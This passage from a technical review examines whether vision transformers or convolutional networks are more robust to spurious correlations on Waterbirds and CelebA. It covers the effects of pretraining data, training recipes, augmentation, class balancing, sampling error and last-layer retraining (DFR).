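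The six models' average accuracies range from 54.2% for BiT R50x1 to 72.9% for ViT-B/16. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would be more accurate than all six. The ViT models have higher averages than the BiT models, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because a network can raise its average on this test set by answering "landbird" more often.

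The result also shows that a low WGA on Waterbirds can have more than one cause. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, sorts datasets by how their training and test images differ. It lists Waterbirds under three headings: a spurious correlation between bird and background, an imbalance between the backgrounds (land is much more common than water) and an imbalance between the classes (fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds). Pretraining may therefore raise WGA partly because the network gets better at recognising a rare class, and not only because it relies less on the background.

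Another experiment by Ghosal and Li helps measure the benefit of pretraining. They fine-tuned the ImageNet-21k versions of DeiT-III and BiT on a quarter of the Waterbirds training set, or 1,199 images, of which only 13 show waterbirds on land. The table compares these scores with those of the ImageNet-1k versions fine-tuned on all 4,795 images.

| Model | ImageNet-1k, all of Waterbirds | ImageNet-21k, a quarter of Waterbirds |
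|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 69.8 | 67.2 |
| DeiT-III Small | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| BiT R50x3 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| BiT R101x1 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| BiT R50x1 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

In each row the two scores differ by less than three points. For these six networks, switching from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k pretraining helps about as much as training on four times as many bird photographs, and this is true of both the transformers and the convolutional networks. With a tenth of the training set, or 480 images, the ImageNet-21k networks drop further, to between 49.3% and 60.6%. A good pretraining set reduces the number of counterexamples a network needs, but all six still depend on them.

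### How the conclusion changed between preprint and journal

In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Ghosal, Ming and Li wrote that after pretraining on a large enough dataset, "ViT models are more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs" (convolutional neural networks). Ghosal and Li left this comparison out of the abstract of the journal version, where they wrote that larger models and more pretraining data significantly improve the robustness of transformers. They also changed the research question in the introduction from whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to whether vision transformers are robust.

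The claim about small pretraining sets changed even more. Ghosal, Ming and Li had used DeiT, which has the ViT architecture, as their transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Its three sizes reached a WGA of 41.8% to 46.7% on Waterbirds, while BiT reached 60.3% to 64.9%. They concluded that transformers do much worse than convolutional networks of comparable size when pretraining data is limited. They suggested that transformers may pick up spurious features more easily because they lack the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks about neighbouring pixels.

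The journal version replaces DeiT with DeiT-III. Pretrained on the same ImageNet-1k images, the Small model reaches 65.1% and the Base model 69.6%, so a new training recipe for nearly the same architecture removed the whole deficit. Ghosal and Li now conclude that both kinds of network show limited robustness after pretraining on a small set. The new results also weaken the explanation that DeiT did worse because it has fewer built-in assumptions, since DeiT-III has just as few and does slightly better than BiT.

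The older claim has some support for ImageNet-21k, where the transformer is ahead in all six pairs of similar size, though its lead ranges from 1.1 to 10.8 points. The journal version also keeps the preprint's comparison of ViT and BiT, including the explanation that ViT is more robust because it generalises better from minority images. Ghosal and Li dropped the general ranking from the abstract, and their own results support that decision. The new abstract also needs a qualification, since on Waterbirds the largest model of each family did best only with ImageNet-21k.

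### Image-text and self-supervised pretraining

Many current vision networks are pretrained without ImageNet labels. Image-text pretraining, as in CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar outputs. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from images without labels or captions, for instance by learning to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Either method could change how the two architectures compare, but testing this requires a transformer and a convolutional network pretrained on the same images.

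*Battle of the Backbones*, by Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, compares publicly available pretrained networks on classification, object detection, image retrieval and other tasks, using more than 1,500 training runs. It scores each network by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average on a task. The rank correlation between these scores and the size of the pretraining set was 0.72 for vision transformers and 0.33 for convolutional networks, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. This fits the steep gain that Ghosal and Li found for Swin, but it is weaker evidence because the networks also differ in how they were pretrained.

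In the same benchmark, however, ConvNeXt ranked ahead of SwinV2, the successor of Swin, when the two shared pretraining data. Among networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, a ConvNeXt-Tiny and a SwinV2-Tiny, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ranked first and second overall. At the Base size, with ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt was again first and SwinV2 second, although the SwinV2 model had additional training on ImageNet-1k. The order was the same on classification tests with unusual images, such as sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The reversal between Swin and ConvNeXt on Waterbirds does not appear in these more general tests.

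The benchmark by Goldblum and colleagues also includes a ResNet and a ViT, both trained on ImageNet-1k with DINO, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. The small DINO ViT ranked third among the small networks, ahead of every ResNet-50, so the transformer had better general performance when the images and training method were the same. The benchmark doesn't include Waterbirds or CelebA, so its results can't show whether the DINO ViT relies less on backgrounds than the DINO ResNet.

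In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), a ViT-B that started from DINOv2, a later self-supervised model, beat all earlier robustness methods on Waterbirds and MetaShift (a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings) after plain fine-tuning. The same ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet did not. The paper attributes this to self-supervised pretraining, but DINOv2 also learned from a different and much larger collection of images, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The result shows that pretraining can decide the outcome for a single transformer architecture. Whether the same is true of convolutional networks is open, since the comparison did not include one.

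For CLIP models, the main test of reliance on backgrounds is CounterAnimals, which Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how much accuracy drops between a "common" set of natural animal photographs with usual backgrounds and a "counter" set with unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the drop exceeds five points for all the CLIP models in the original study. For two large vision transformers, the drops were about 10 and 6 points, and they stayed nearly the same when the paper's own method masked out the background before classifying the object. This suggests that the background is not the only cause of the gap.

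*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking parts of the images and recording how the predictions change. It attributes the errors on CounterAnimals mainly to differences in viewpoint and in the animal's size in the picture, and to confusion between similar species. Comparing CLIP transformers with CLIP convolutional networks on this dataset would therefore measure other weaknesses as well as reliance on backgrounds, even if the models had the same pretraining data.

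The most closely controlled experiments with shared data are in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which studies the traces, invisible to people, that cameras and file compression leave in an image's pixels. These traces can be spuriously correlated with the image's content. In a large web collection, for example, photographs of birds and of kitchens tend to have different exposure times. A network can then use the trace as evidence for the content, just as it can use water as evidence for a waterbird.

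To measure this for JPEG compression, they classified each test image by comparing it with the most similar images in a labelled reference set. In the first run, the reference images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the second run, this was reversed. The score is the accuracy in the first run minus the accuracy in the second, so it is zero for a network unaffected by compression and large for one that relies on it.

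Stojnić and colleagues first compared ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT (a ViT that accepts patches of different sizes) with ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k pretraining. In all four families, the ImageNet-21k version was more sensitive to these traces. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the larger set helped every model. They attribute the difference to the content of the two sets. The association between compression settings and class labels, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison alone would not prove much.

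They therefore ran a controlled test with three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, all drawn from the same web collection. The association between camera settings and topic was weak in one set (0.166), the same as in the full collection in another (0.255), and strong in the third (0.396). They trained a ResNet-50, a ViT-S/16 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on each set, using the CLIP method and the same optimiser settings. Each network then had to find a photograph with the same content as a query photograph but taken with a different type of camera. The wrong answers came either from the same type of camera as the query or from a different one.

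For all three architectures, training on the set with the strong association made the type of camera matter more and ordinary recognition worse, while training on the set with the weak association did the opposite. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot be the reason. Stojnić and colleagues report the same pattern after tying compression settings to the classes of ImageNet-1k and training a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ViT. They do not rank the architectures by sensitivity, so transformers and convolutional networks may still differ in how strongly they respond.

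They also found that the self-supervised DINO models were less sensitive to these traces than networks trained with labels or captions. They argue that a network that never has to predict a label gains less from a cue that correlates with the label. The DINO models are still somewhat sensitive because the traces help them recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph.

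## How training recipes and chance move the scores

ViT, DeiT and DeiT-III models of the same size have nearly the same architecture. When they are also pretrained on the same images, comparing their scores shows how much the training recipe alone can change worst-group accuracy (WGA).

### Two recipes for nearly the same transformer

The table gives WGA on Waterbirds in percent, from the two versions of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*.

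| Pretraining set | Size | Other recipe | DeiT-III | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | Base | 89.3 (ViT) | 82.5 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-21k | Small | 85.5 (ViT) | 76.2 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet-1k | Base | 44.6 (DeiT) | 69.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | Small | 46.7 (DeiT) | 65.1 | 18.4 |

These differences are roughly equal to or larger than the 8.8-point gap between ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3. If the 2022 comparison had used DeiT-III instead of ViT, the Base model would have led R50x3 by 2.0 points, and the Small model would have led R50x1 by 1.1 points instead of 10.4. Most of the reported advantage of transformers over BiT with ImageNet-21k therefore depends on which published transformer the comparison uses.

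With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the training recipe determines whether the transformer or the convolutional network scores higher. DeiT-B scores 15.7 points below BiT R50x3, while DeiT-III-B scores 9.3 points above it, so the deficit that Ghosal, Ming and Li found in the preprint applies to DeiT, not to transformers in general.

The recipe also inflated the preprint's estimate of how much a transformer gains from the larger dataset. It compared DeiT-B on ImageNet-1k with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k, a difference of 44.7 points, but that step changes the recipe as well as the images. DeiT-III-B, which has a version for each dataset, splits the step into three parts:

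89.3 − 44.6 = 25.0 (DeiT to DeiT-III, small set) + 12.9 (small set to large set) + 6.8 (DeiT-III to ViT, large set)

The change of dataset accounts for less than a third of the difference. Comparing the two models through a different intermediate step could give a different split, but there is no ImageNet-1k score for ViT-B/16 to test this.

The DeiT-III recipe, which added 25 points of WGA on Waterbirds, does not help on the grey-hair version of CelebA. There, DeiT-B has a WGA of 88.0% and DeiT-III-B 87.2%, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. One possible reason is that minority images are much more common in the grey-hair task, which leaves less room for a better recipe to raise WGA.

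### Augmentation during fine-tuning

The recipe for fine-tuning matters too. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned DeiT-III-Small on Waterbirds with 15 combinations of augmentation and regularisation, and BiT R50x1 with seven. They tested several common augmentations:

- RandAugment and AutoAugment apply distortions such as rotations and colour changes.
- Mixup blends two training images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
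- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels according to area.
- Random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

The table shows WGA when each is added to the default settings. The first two columns of scores are for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Added augmentation | DeiT-III-Small | BiT R50x1 | Transformer's lead | BiT R50x1, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
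| None (default) | 76.2 | 75.1 | +1.1 | 63.6 |
| RandAugment | 81.2 | 78.7 | +2.5 | 64.3 |
| AutoAugment | not tested | 78.8 | | 65.4 |
| Mixup | 79.6 | 62.8 | +16.8 | 42.8 |
| CutMix | 77.6 | 40.8 | +36.8 | 20.7 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 76.6 | 52.1 | +24.5 | 31.6 |
| Random erasing | 72.5 | 75.9 | −3.4 | 62.9 |

The worst-group accuracy (WGA) of DeiT-III-Small ranges from 72.5% with random erasing to 81.2% with RandAugment, starting from the same pretrained network. This 8.7-point spread is almost the same as the gap between ViT-B/16 and R50x3, while average accuracy varies by only 2.5 points. More augmentation can hurt, as combining Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and colour changes gives 74.8%, which is below the default. Regularisation has smaller effects. Halving the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raises WGA to 77.7%, and multiplying it by five lowers WGA to 74.0%.

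CutMix affects the convolutional network far more strongly, lowering its score by 34.3 points with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 42.8 with ImageNet-1k. Ghosal and Li comment only on the gains from RandAugment and AutoAugment, and do not explain the losses. The losses may come from how CutMix sets its labels. If it pastes a rectangle from a photograph of a duck on a lake over 30% of a photograph of a woodpecker in a forest, the new label is 70% landbird and 30% waterbird, whatever the rectangle contains. A bird fills only part of its image, so the rectangle may show only water, and the network is then trained to predict 30% waterbird for an image whose only bird is a woodpecker.

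The background helps the network predict the mixed labels that CutMix produces. When both original images have the usual background for their bird, as in about 90% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95), the share of the image showing water equals the waterbird share of the label. The birds' bills and feet carry no information about that share. Mixup has a milder form of the same problem because it keeps both birds visible, and it lowers BiT R50x1's score less than CutMix does.

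This explanation is incomplete, because CutMix raised the WGA of DeiT-III-Small by 1.4 points. Ghosal and Li note that DeiT-III's pretraining already used strong augmentation, which may have prepared it for CutMix images. BiT was also fine-tuned for only 500 steps, and mixed labels may slow learning from the 56 waterbirds on land. Training BiT longer with CutMix would test whether it needed more steps.

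### One recipe for both families, or the best for each

In the main experiments, Ghosal and Li fine-tuned the transformers and BiT with the same optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum) and batch size (512), but other settings differed.

| Setting | ViT | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Length | 1,000 steps (Tiny, Small) or 2,000 (Base) | 500 steps |
| Image resolution | 384 × 384 pixels | not stated |
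| Learning-rate schedule | warm-up, then gradual decay | not stated |
| Limit on gradient size | yes | not stated |

The resolution and cropping of test images can matter a lot for BiT. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested the same trained networks twice, first preparing the images the same way for every model and then using the procedure that the timm library recommends for each. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them, the recommended procedure raised the accuracy of BiT R50x1 from 11.0% to 26.9%. ViT-B/16 stayed at 23% to 24%, so BiT moved from behind ViT to ahead of it without further training.

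Researchers disagree about how to deal with such differences. One approach is to train both families the same way, so that only the architecture varies. Pinto and colleagues object to this, citing a 2021 study in which Bai, Mei and colleagues cut DeiT's training from 300 passes over the data to 100 and removed some of its augmentation and regularisation to bring it closer to a ResNet-50's training. DeiT then performed much worse than it does with its own recipe. Pinto and colleagues argue that such a comparison is of limited use to someone who wants the most robust model available, and they keep each family's standard recipe.

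They object to matching models by parameter count for a similar reason. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, which differ in patch size, both have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image. ConvNeXt-B outperforms the largest BiT on almost all their tests with less than a tenth of the parameters.

If each family has its own recipe, a comparison measures architecture and recipe together, which is enough for choosing a model but not for explaining its score. This is the argument for equal training, but a shared recipe does not isolate the architecture either, because it can suit one family better. In the augmentation experiments, the same change to both networks left the transformer anywhere from 3.4 points behind to 36.8 points ahead, and a study that used only CutMix would have found transformers much more robust.

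A better comparison would search many recipes for each family with equal effort and choose the best on validation images. The augmentation results allow a rough version of this, in which the best score is 81.2% for DeiT-III-Small and 78.8% for BiT R50x1, a lead of 2.3 points for the transformer. But this search covered twice as many settings for the transformer, did not vary learning rate or training length, and chose the best settings by their published test scores.

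Another weakness of using each family's standard recipe is that developers design these recipes mainly for average accuracy on ImageNet, so they may not work well for waterbirds on land. DeiT-B scored only 44.6% even with the recipe its developers chose.

### Class balancing and model size

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, used the same recipe to fine-tune ResNet, ConvNeXt-V2 (a revised ConvNeXt) and Swin networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. On Waterbirds, they trained each network for 100 passes with AdamW and the same learning rate, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They trained every run to completion, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained for up to 300 passes and reported the pass with the highest WGA on the validation set, which hides any later decline.

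The main variable was class balancing, which gives the two labels equal weight in training without using any information about backgrounds. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and there are several ways to even this out:

- **Subsetting** discards randomly chosen images from the larger class until the classes are equal.
- **Upsampling** keeps all images but draws those of the smaller class more often.
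- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss on the smaller class.
- **Mixture balancing**, which LaBonte and colleagues propose, discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one.

Subsetting lowers WGA on Waterbirds, where it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On the blond-hair version of CelebA, subsetting helps because all 1,387 blond men stay in the training set and their share rises from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Upsampling and upweighting fail on CelebA, where WGA collapses as training continues. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the few blond men, who appear repeatedly in training. Stopping training at the right moment seems to prevent the collapse.

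For ConvNeXt-V2 Base, mixture balancing had the best WGA on Waterbirds (81.1%, against 79.9% for upsampling), and subsetting had the best on CelebA (74.1%). The balancing methods ranked mostly the same for Swin and ResNet, although the scores differed between families. Average accuracy barely reflects these effects. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that it is nearly identical on both datasets for ordinary training and the three simpler balancing methods.

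LaBonte and colleagues' plots of scores by model size show that balancing also changes the effect of size. They tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, WGA rose with size, by up to 12 points among networks that fit all their training images. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell. Swin showed the same pattern across three sizes. For ResNet, balancing increased the benefit of larger models on Waterbirds, while on CelebA it raised the scores but did not change the trend.

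Ghosal and Li found that, with ImageNet-1k pretraining, the largest model was never the best in its family. They trained without class balancing, so the pattern may be due more to the imbalance between landbirds and waterbirds than to a limit of large networks.

The 81.1% for ConvNeXt-V2 Base is also 15 points above the score Ghosal and Li report for the original ConvNeXt Base with the same pretraining images. It is higher than the scores of all their transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the best of which reached 69.8%, and slightly higher than that of BiT R50x3 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. These differences cannot be attributed to class balancing alone, because ConvNeXt-V2 also has a modified architecture, a different pretraining method and a different fine-tuning recipe. But a purely convolutional network can reach more than 80% without pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

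### Sampling error and random seeds

Some of the published gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A WGA on Waterbirds usually rests on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, and another 642 images of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If p is the accuracy and n the number of images, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

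With n = 642 test images, the standard error is 1.2 points for ViT-B/16 (p = 0.893) and 1.6 points for BiT R50x3 (p = 0.805). The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 points. A gap has to be about 1.96 times its standard error, here 3.9 points, for chance in the choice of test images to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level.

The table applies this calculation to the main comparisons on Waterbirds. A minus sign means that the first model is behind.

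| Comparison | Pretraining set | Gap | Margin needed | Exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | +8.8 | 3.9 | yes |
| ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | +10.4 | 4.3 | yes |
| DeiT-III Base and BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | +2.0 | 4.2 | no |
| DeiT-III Small and BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | +1.1 | 4.7 | no |
| Swin Base and ConvNeXt Base | ImageNet-21k | +10.8 | 4.2 | yes |
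| Swin Base and ConvNeXt Base | ImageNet-1k | −4.4 | 5.2 | no |
| Swin Tiny and ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-1k | −12.5 | 5.4 | yes |
| ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III Base | ImageNet-21k | +6.8 | 3.8 | yes |
| DeiT-III Base and DeiT-B | ImageNet-1k | +25.0 | 5.2 | yes |

The margins are probably somewhat too wide, because they treat the two scores as independent even though both networks classify the same 642 images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A gap of four or five points is therefore borderline. Swin's lead over ConvNeXt with ImageNet-21k is well outside the margin, but its deficit with ImageNet-1k is clear only at the Tiny size. DeiT-III's leads over BiT with ImageNet-21k could easily be chance.

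The drops in BiT R50x1's score with CutMix and Mixup are far too large to be due to chance. DeiT-III-Small gains 5.0 points from RandAugment, just over its margin of 4.5, but this is the best result among 14 alternatives to the default. Even if none of the 14 had a real effect and the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would cross its margin. The 1.2-point advantage of mixture balancing over upsampling is well within the margin. On the blond-hair version of CelebA, where the smallest test group has only 180 images, a single score of 74.1% has a standard error of 3.3 points.

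Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds measures a separate source of variation and does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same test images. For ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3, the standard deviations over three runs are 2.0 and 1.0 points, so the averages have standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.6. Including these raises the margin for the 8.8-point gap from 3.9 to about 4.6 points, which is still smaller than the gap. Ghosal and Li give no standard deviations for Swin, ConvNeXt or DeiT-III, so the same correction is not possible for them.

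LaBonte and colleagues point out that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, but they keep the original version so that their scores remain comparable with earlier work. When a network correctly classifies a mislabelled bird in the test set, the answer is scored as an error, and neither more seeds nor a larger test set would remove this effect.

None of these margins accounts for chance in pretraining. A claim about an architecture therefore has a wider margin than a claim about one set of weights, but these experiments do not measure how much wider.

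## Robust features or a better last layer

WGA measures a whole network, so a low score does not reveal which part of it is at fault. Image classifiers of both families have two parts. The feature extractor, which is everything before the last layer, turns an image x into a list of numbers e(x), called features. The last layer multiplies the features by weights w and adds them up:

score = w · e(x) + b

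On Waterbirds, a network can misclassify waterbirds on land because its features contain too little information about the bird, in which case no choice of last-layer weights will help. Or its features may describe the bird well, but the last layer gives too much weight to background features.

Suppose a duck adds 3 to the score, a water background adds 4 and a land background subtracts 4. The duck scores 7 on a lake and −1 in a forest, so the network classifies it as a landbird in the forest. Halving the weight of the background would correct the error, since 3 − 2 = 1.

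### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network still has bird features after ordinary training. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then measured its WGA on ordinary test images and on test images of the birds against plain grey.

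| Training images | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95%, as in Waterbirds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The strength of the spurious correlation greatly affects accuracy on ordinary test images but has almost no effect when the birds are shown on grey backgrounds. Even the network that never saw a counterexample classifies birds on grey about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its features therefore contain enough information to recognise the birds, but the background overrides it on ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that a network's outputs for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the duck example.

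The network in the last row was trained only on grey images, so it had no spurious correlation to learn, yet its WGA on ordinary images is only 75.2%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently cause errors too.

### Refitting the last layer

If the last layer is at fault, replacing it should be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, works as follows:

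1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, biased training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a balanced set from held-out images, with all the images of the smallest group and an equal number drawn at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each waterbird group and 466 or 467 in each landbird group, so the balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532 images.
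4. Run the frozen network on these images and fit a new last layer to the resulting features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

Step 4 is logistic regression with a penalty on the weights. With y = 1 for waterbirds and y = −1 for landbirds, it minimises

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · e(x) + b))) + λ × Σ |wₖ|

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer can drop features that do not help. This matters because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, almost four times the number of images in the balanced set. The only setting to tune is the penalty's strength, λ, which Kirichenko and colleagues choose using one half of the validation images before refitting the layer on all of them.

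The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with CelebA in its blond-hair version. The averages use the training-set weights.

| | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| ERM, then DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Average accuracy falls by about four points on both datasets because the new last layer relies less on the spurious feature, which helps on the majority groups.

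The gain in WGA partly reflects extra information. ERM trains on 56 waterbirds on land, while DFR fits its last layer on a further 133 and needs group labels to identify them. The balanced set also contains as many waterbirds as landbirds, so some of the improvement may come from correcting the excess of landbirds in the training set rather than from ignoring the background.

### What DFR removes from a comparison

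Izmailov and colleagues use DFR to compare the features that networks learn. If every network gets a new last layer in the same way, the remaining differences in WGA should reflect the features. They first apply DFR to group DRO, the training method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss instead of the average loss.

| Training method (ResNet-50) | Waterbirds, before DFR | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, before DFR | CelebA, after DFR |
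|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 | 91.1 | 44.0 | 89.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

Group DRO leads by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA before DFR, but the two methods are within two points of each other after it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by producing a better last layer.

Some effects of the training recipe also shrink after DFR. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest WGA before DFR, about five points below the best setting, and the highest after it. Izmailov and colleagues found that five epochs were enough for a nearly optimal score after DFR, and that longer training did not lower that score even where it lowered the score before DFR. The fine-tuning schedules in the 2022 comparison of ViT and BiT differed by a factor of four, and a comparison after DFR would be less sensitive to that difference.

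Augmentation can still damage the features themselves. Random erasing lowered the WGA after DFR on Waterbirds, possibly because a blank rectangle is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. When Izmailov and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict the background type from the features, it scored 91.8% with random erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the second figure.

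### Convolutional networks and transformers after DFR

In their largest experiment, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on blond-hair CelebA. The convolutional networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt. The transformers included ViT, DeiT and BEiT, which learns from images with hidden patches. Some networks had no pretraining, while others were pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-22k, with or without labels.

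After DFR, WGA rises almost linearly with ordinary average accuracy. In the fitted lines, each additional point of average accuracy corresponds to 3.9 more points of WGA on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA. The r² of both fits, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.0. Izmailov and colleagues report that the trend holds for both transformers and convolutional networks. If so, a transformer and a convolutional network with the same average accuracy should have about the same WGA after DFR.

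Before DFR, the relationship is looser. Many networks have a WGA of around 20% on Waterbirds although their average accuracies differ. On CelebA's blond-hair task, the highest WGA that any of the 78 networks reaches with ERM alone is 51%. That network is a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and its average accuracy is lower than that of the largest ConvNeXt (95.45% against 96.2%). The linear trend is also weak on a set of chest X-rays (r² = 0.2), although the standard form of DFR does not apply there because one of the four groups is missing.

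Before DFR, ConvNeXt Large has a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds, within half a point of ViT-B/16. Retraining its last layer with DFR raises that to 97.2%. If waterbirds on land are the worst group both times, errors among their 642 test images fall from about 71 to about 18. Most of the errors before DFR therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features. The 76.7% that Ghosal and Li report for the smaller ConvNeXt Base is also a score before DFR, so it does not show that ConvNeXt's features are poor.

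The experiment is a limited comparison of architectures. The claim that both families follow the same trend is based on scatter plots, not separate fits for each family, so a gap of two or three points could go unnoticed. All networks used the same default settings, which Izmailov and colleagues describe as suboptimal for some of the ViT models. The survey also omits BiT, so it does not show whether ViT-B/16 would keep its 8.8-point lead over BiT R50x3 after DFR.

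### Frozen networks and the birds in ImageNet

To test how much a network learns from Waterbirds itself, Izmailov and colleagues skipped the first step of DFR and fitted a last layer on group-balanced data to networks that had only general pretraining.

| Network | Pretraining | WGA after DFR, no training on Waterbirds | WGA after DFR, fine-tuned on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 88.2 | 92.9 |
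| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The frozen ResNet-50 scores 13 points higher than the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 fully trained on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning and then refitting the last layer adds another 4.7 points, but the gain is uncertain, since Izmailov and colleagues obtained 91.1% for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 in their comparison with group DRO. For ConvNeXt Large, training on Waterbirds makes almost no difference. The ConvNeXt Large that reached 97.2% had additional pretraining on ImageNet-1k, so its three-point advantage over the one in the table is not an effect of training on Waterbirds.

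Izmailov and colleagues do not find the 94% surprising, because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k. A network pretrained on ImageNet-22k has already learned to tell these birds apart, so the new last layer only has to sort them into two categories. They warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

The overlap, rather than a general resistance to spurious features, may also explain some of the rise in WGA that Ghosal and Li found with the larger ImageNet-21k pretraining set. However, the overlap alone cannot explain why Swin gained more than ConvNeXt, since both were pretrained on the same birds.

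CelebA is a useful check because its task is further from the ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning on CelebA improved the WGA after DFR for every network. The best frozen network, a ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one reached 92.2%. For many networks, fine-tuning also made gender harder to predict from the features, but in Waterbirds it had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be predicted. Fine-tuning can thus weaken the spurious feature as well as strengthen the core feature.

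Pretraining also helps more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights had a WGA after DFR of 56% on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the same architecture scored 85% to 94% on Waterbirds, depending on the pretraining method, but only 87% to 89% on CelebA. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, which probably explains why a network can learn the features for hair colour without pretraining. On Waterbirds, pretraining with labels gave the best result, and three self-supervised methods came within nine points of it.

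### Why linear probes score so much lower

Ghosal and Li drew the opposite conclusion about frozen networks. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, they froze ViT and BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained only a linear classifier on top (a linear probe). Unlike DFR, a linear probe uses the ordinary training set. The table compares the probes with the fully fine-tuned networks.

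| Model | Probe, WGA on training images | Probe, WGA on test images | Fine-tuned, WGA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| BiT R50x3 | 100 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT R101x1 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT R50x1 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 75.1 |

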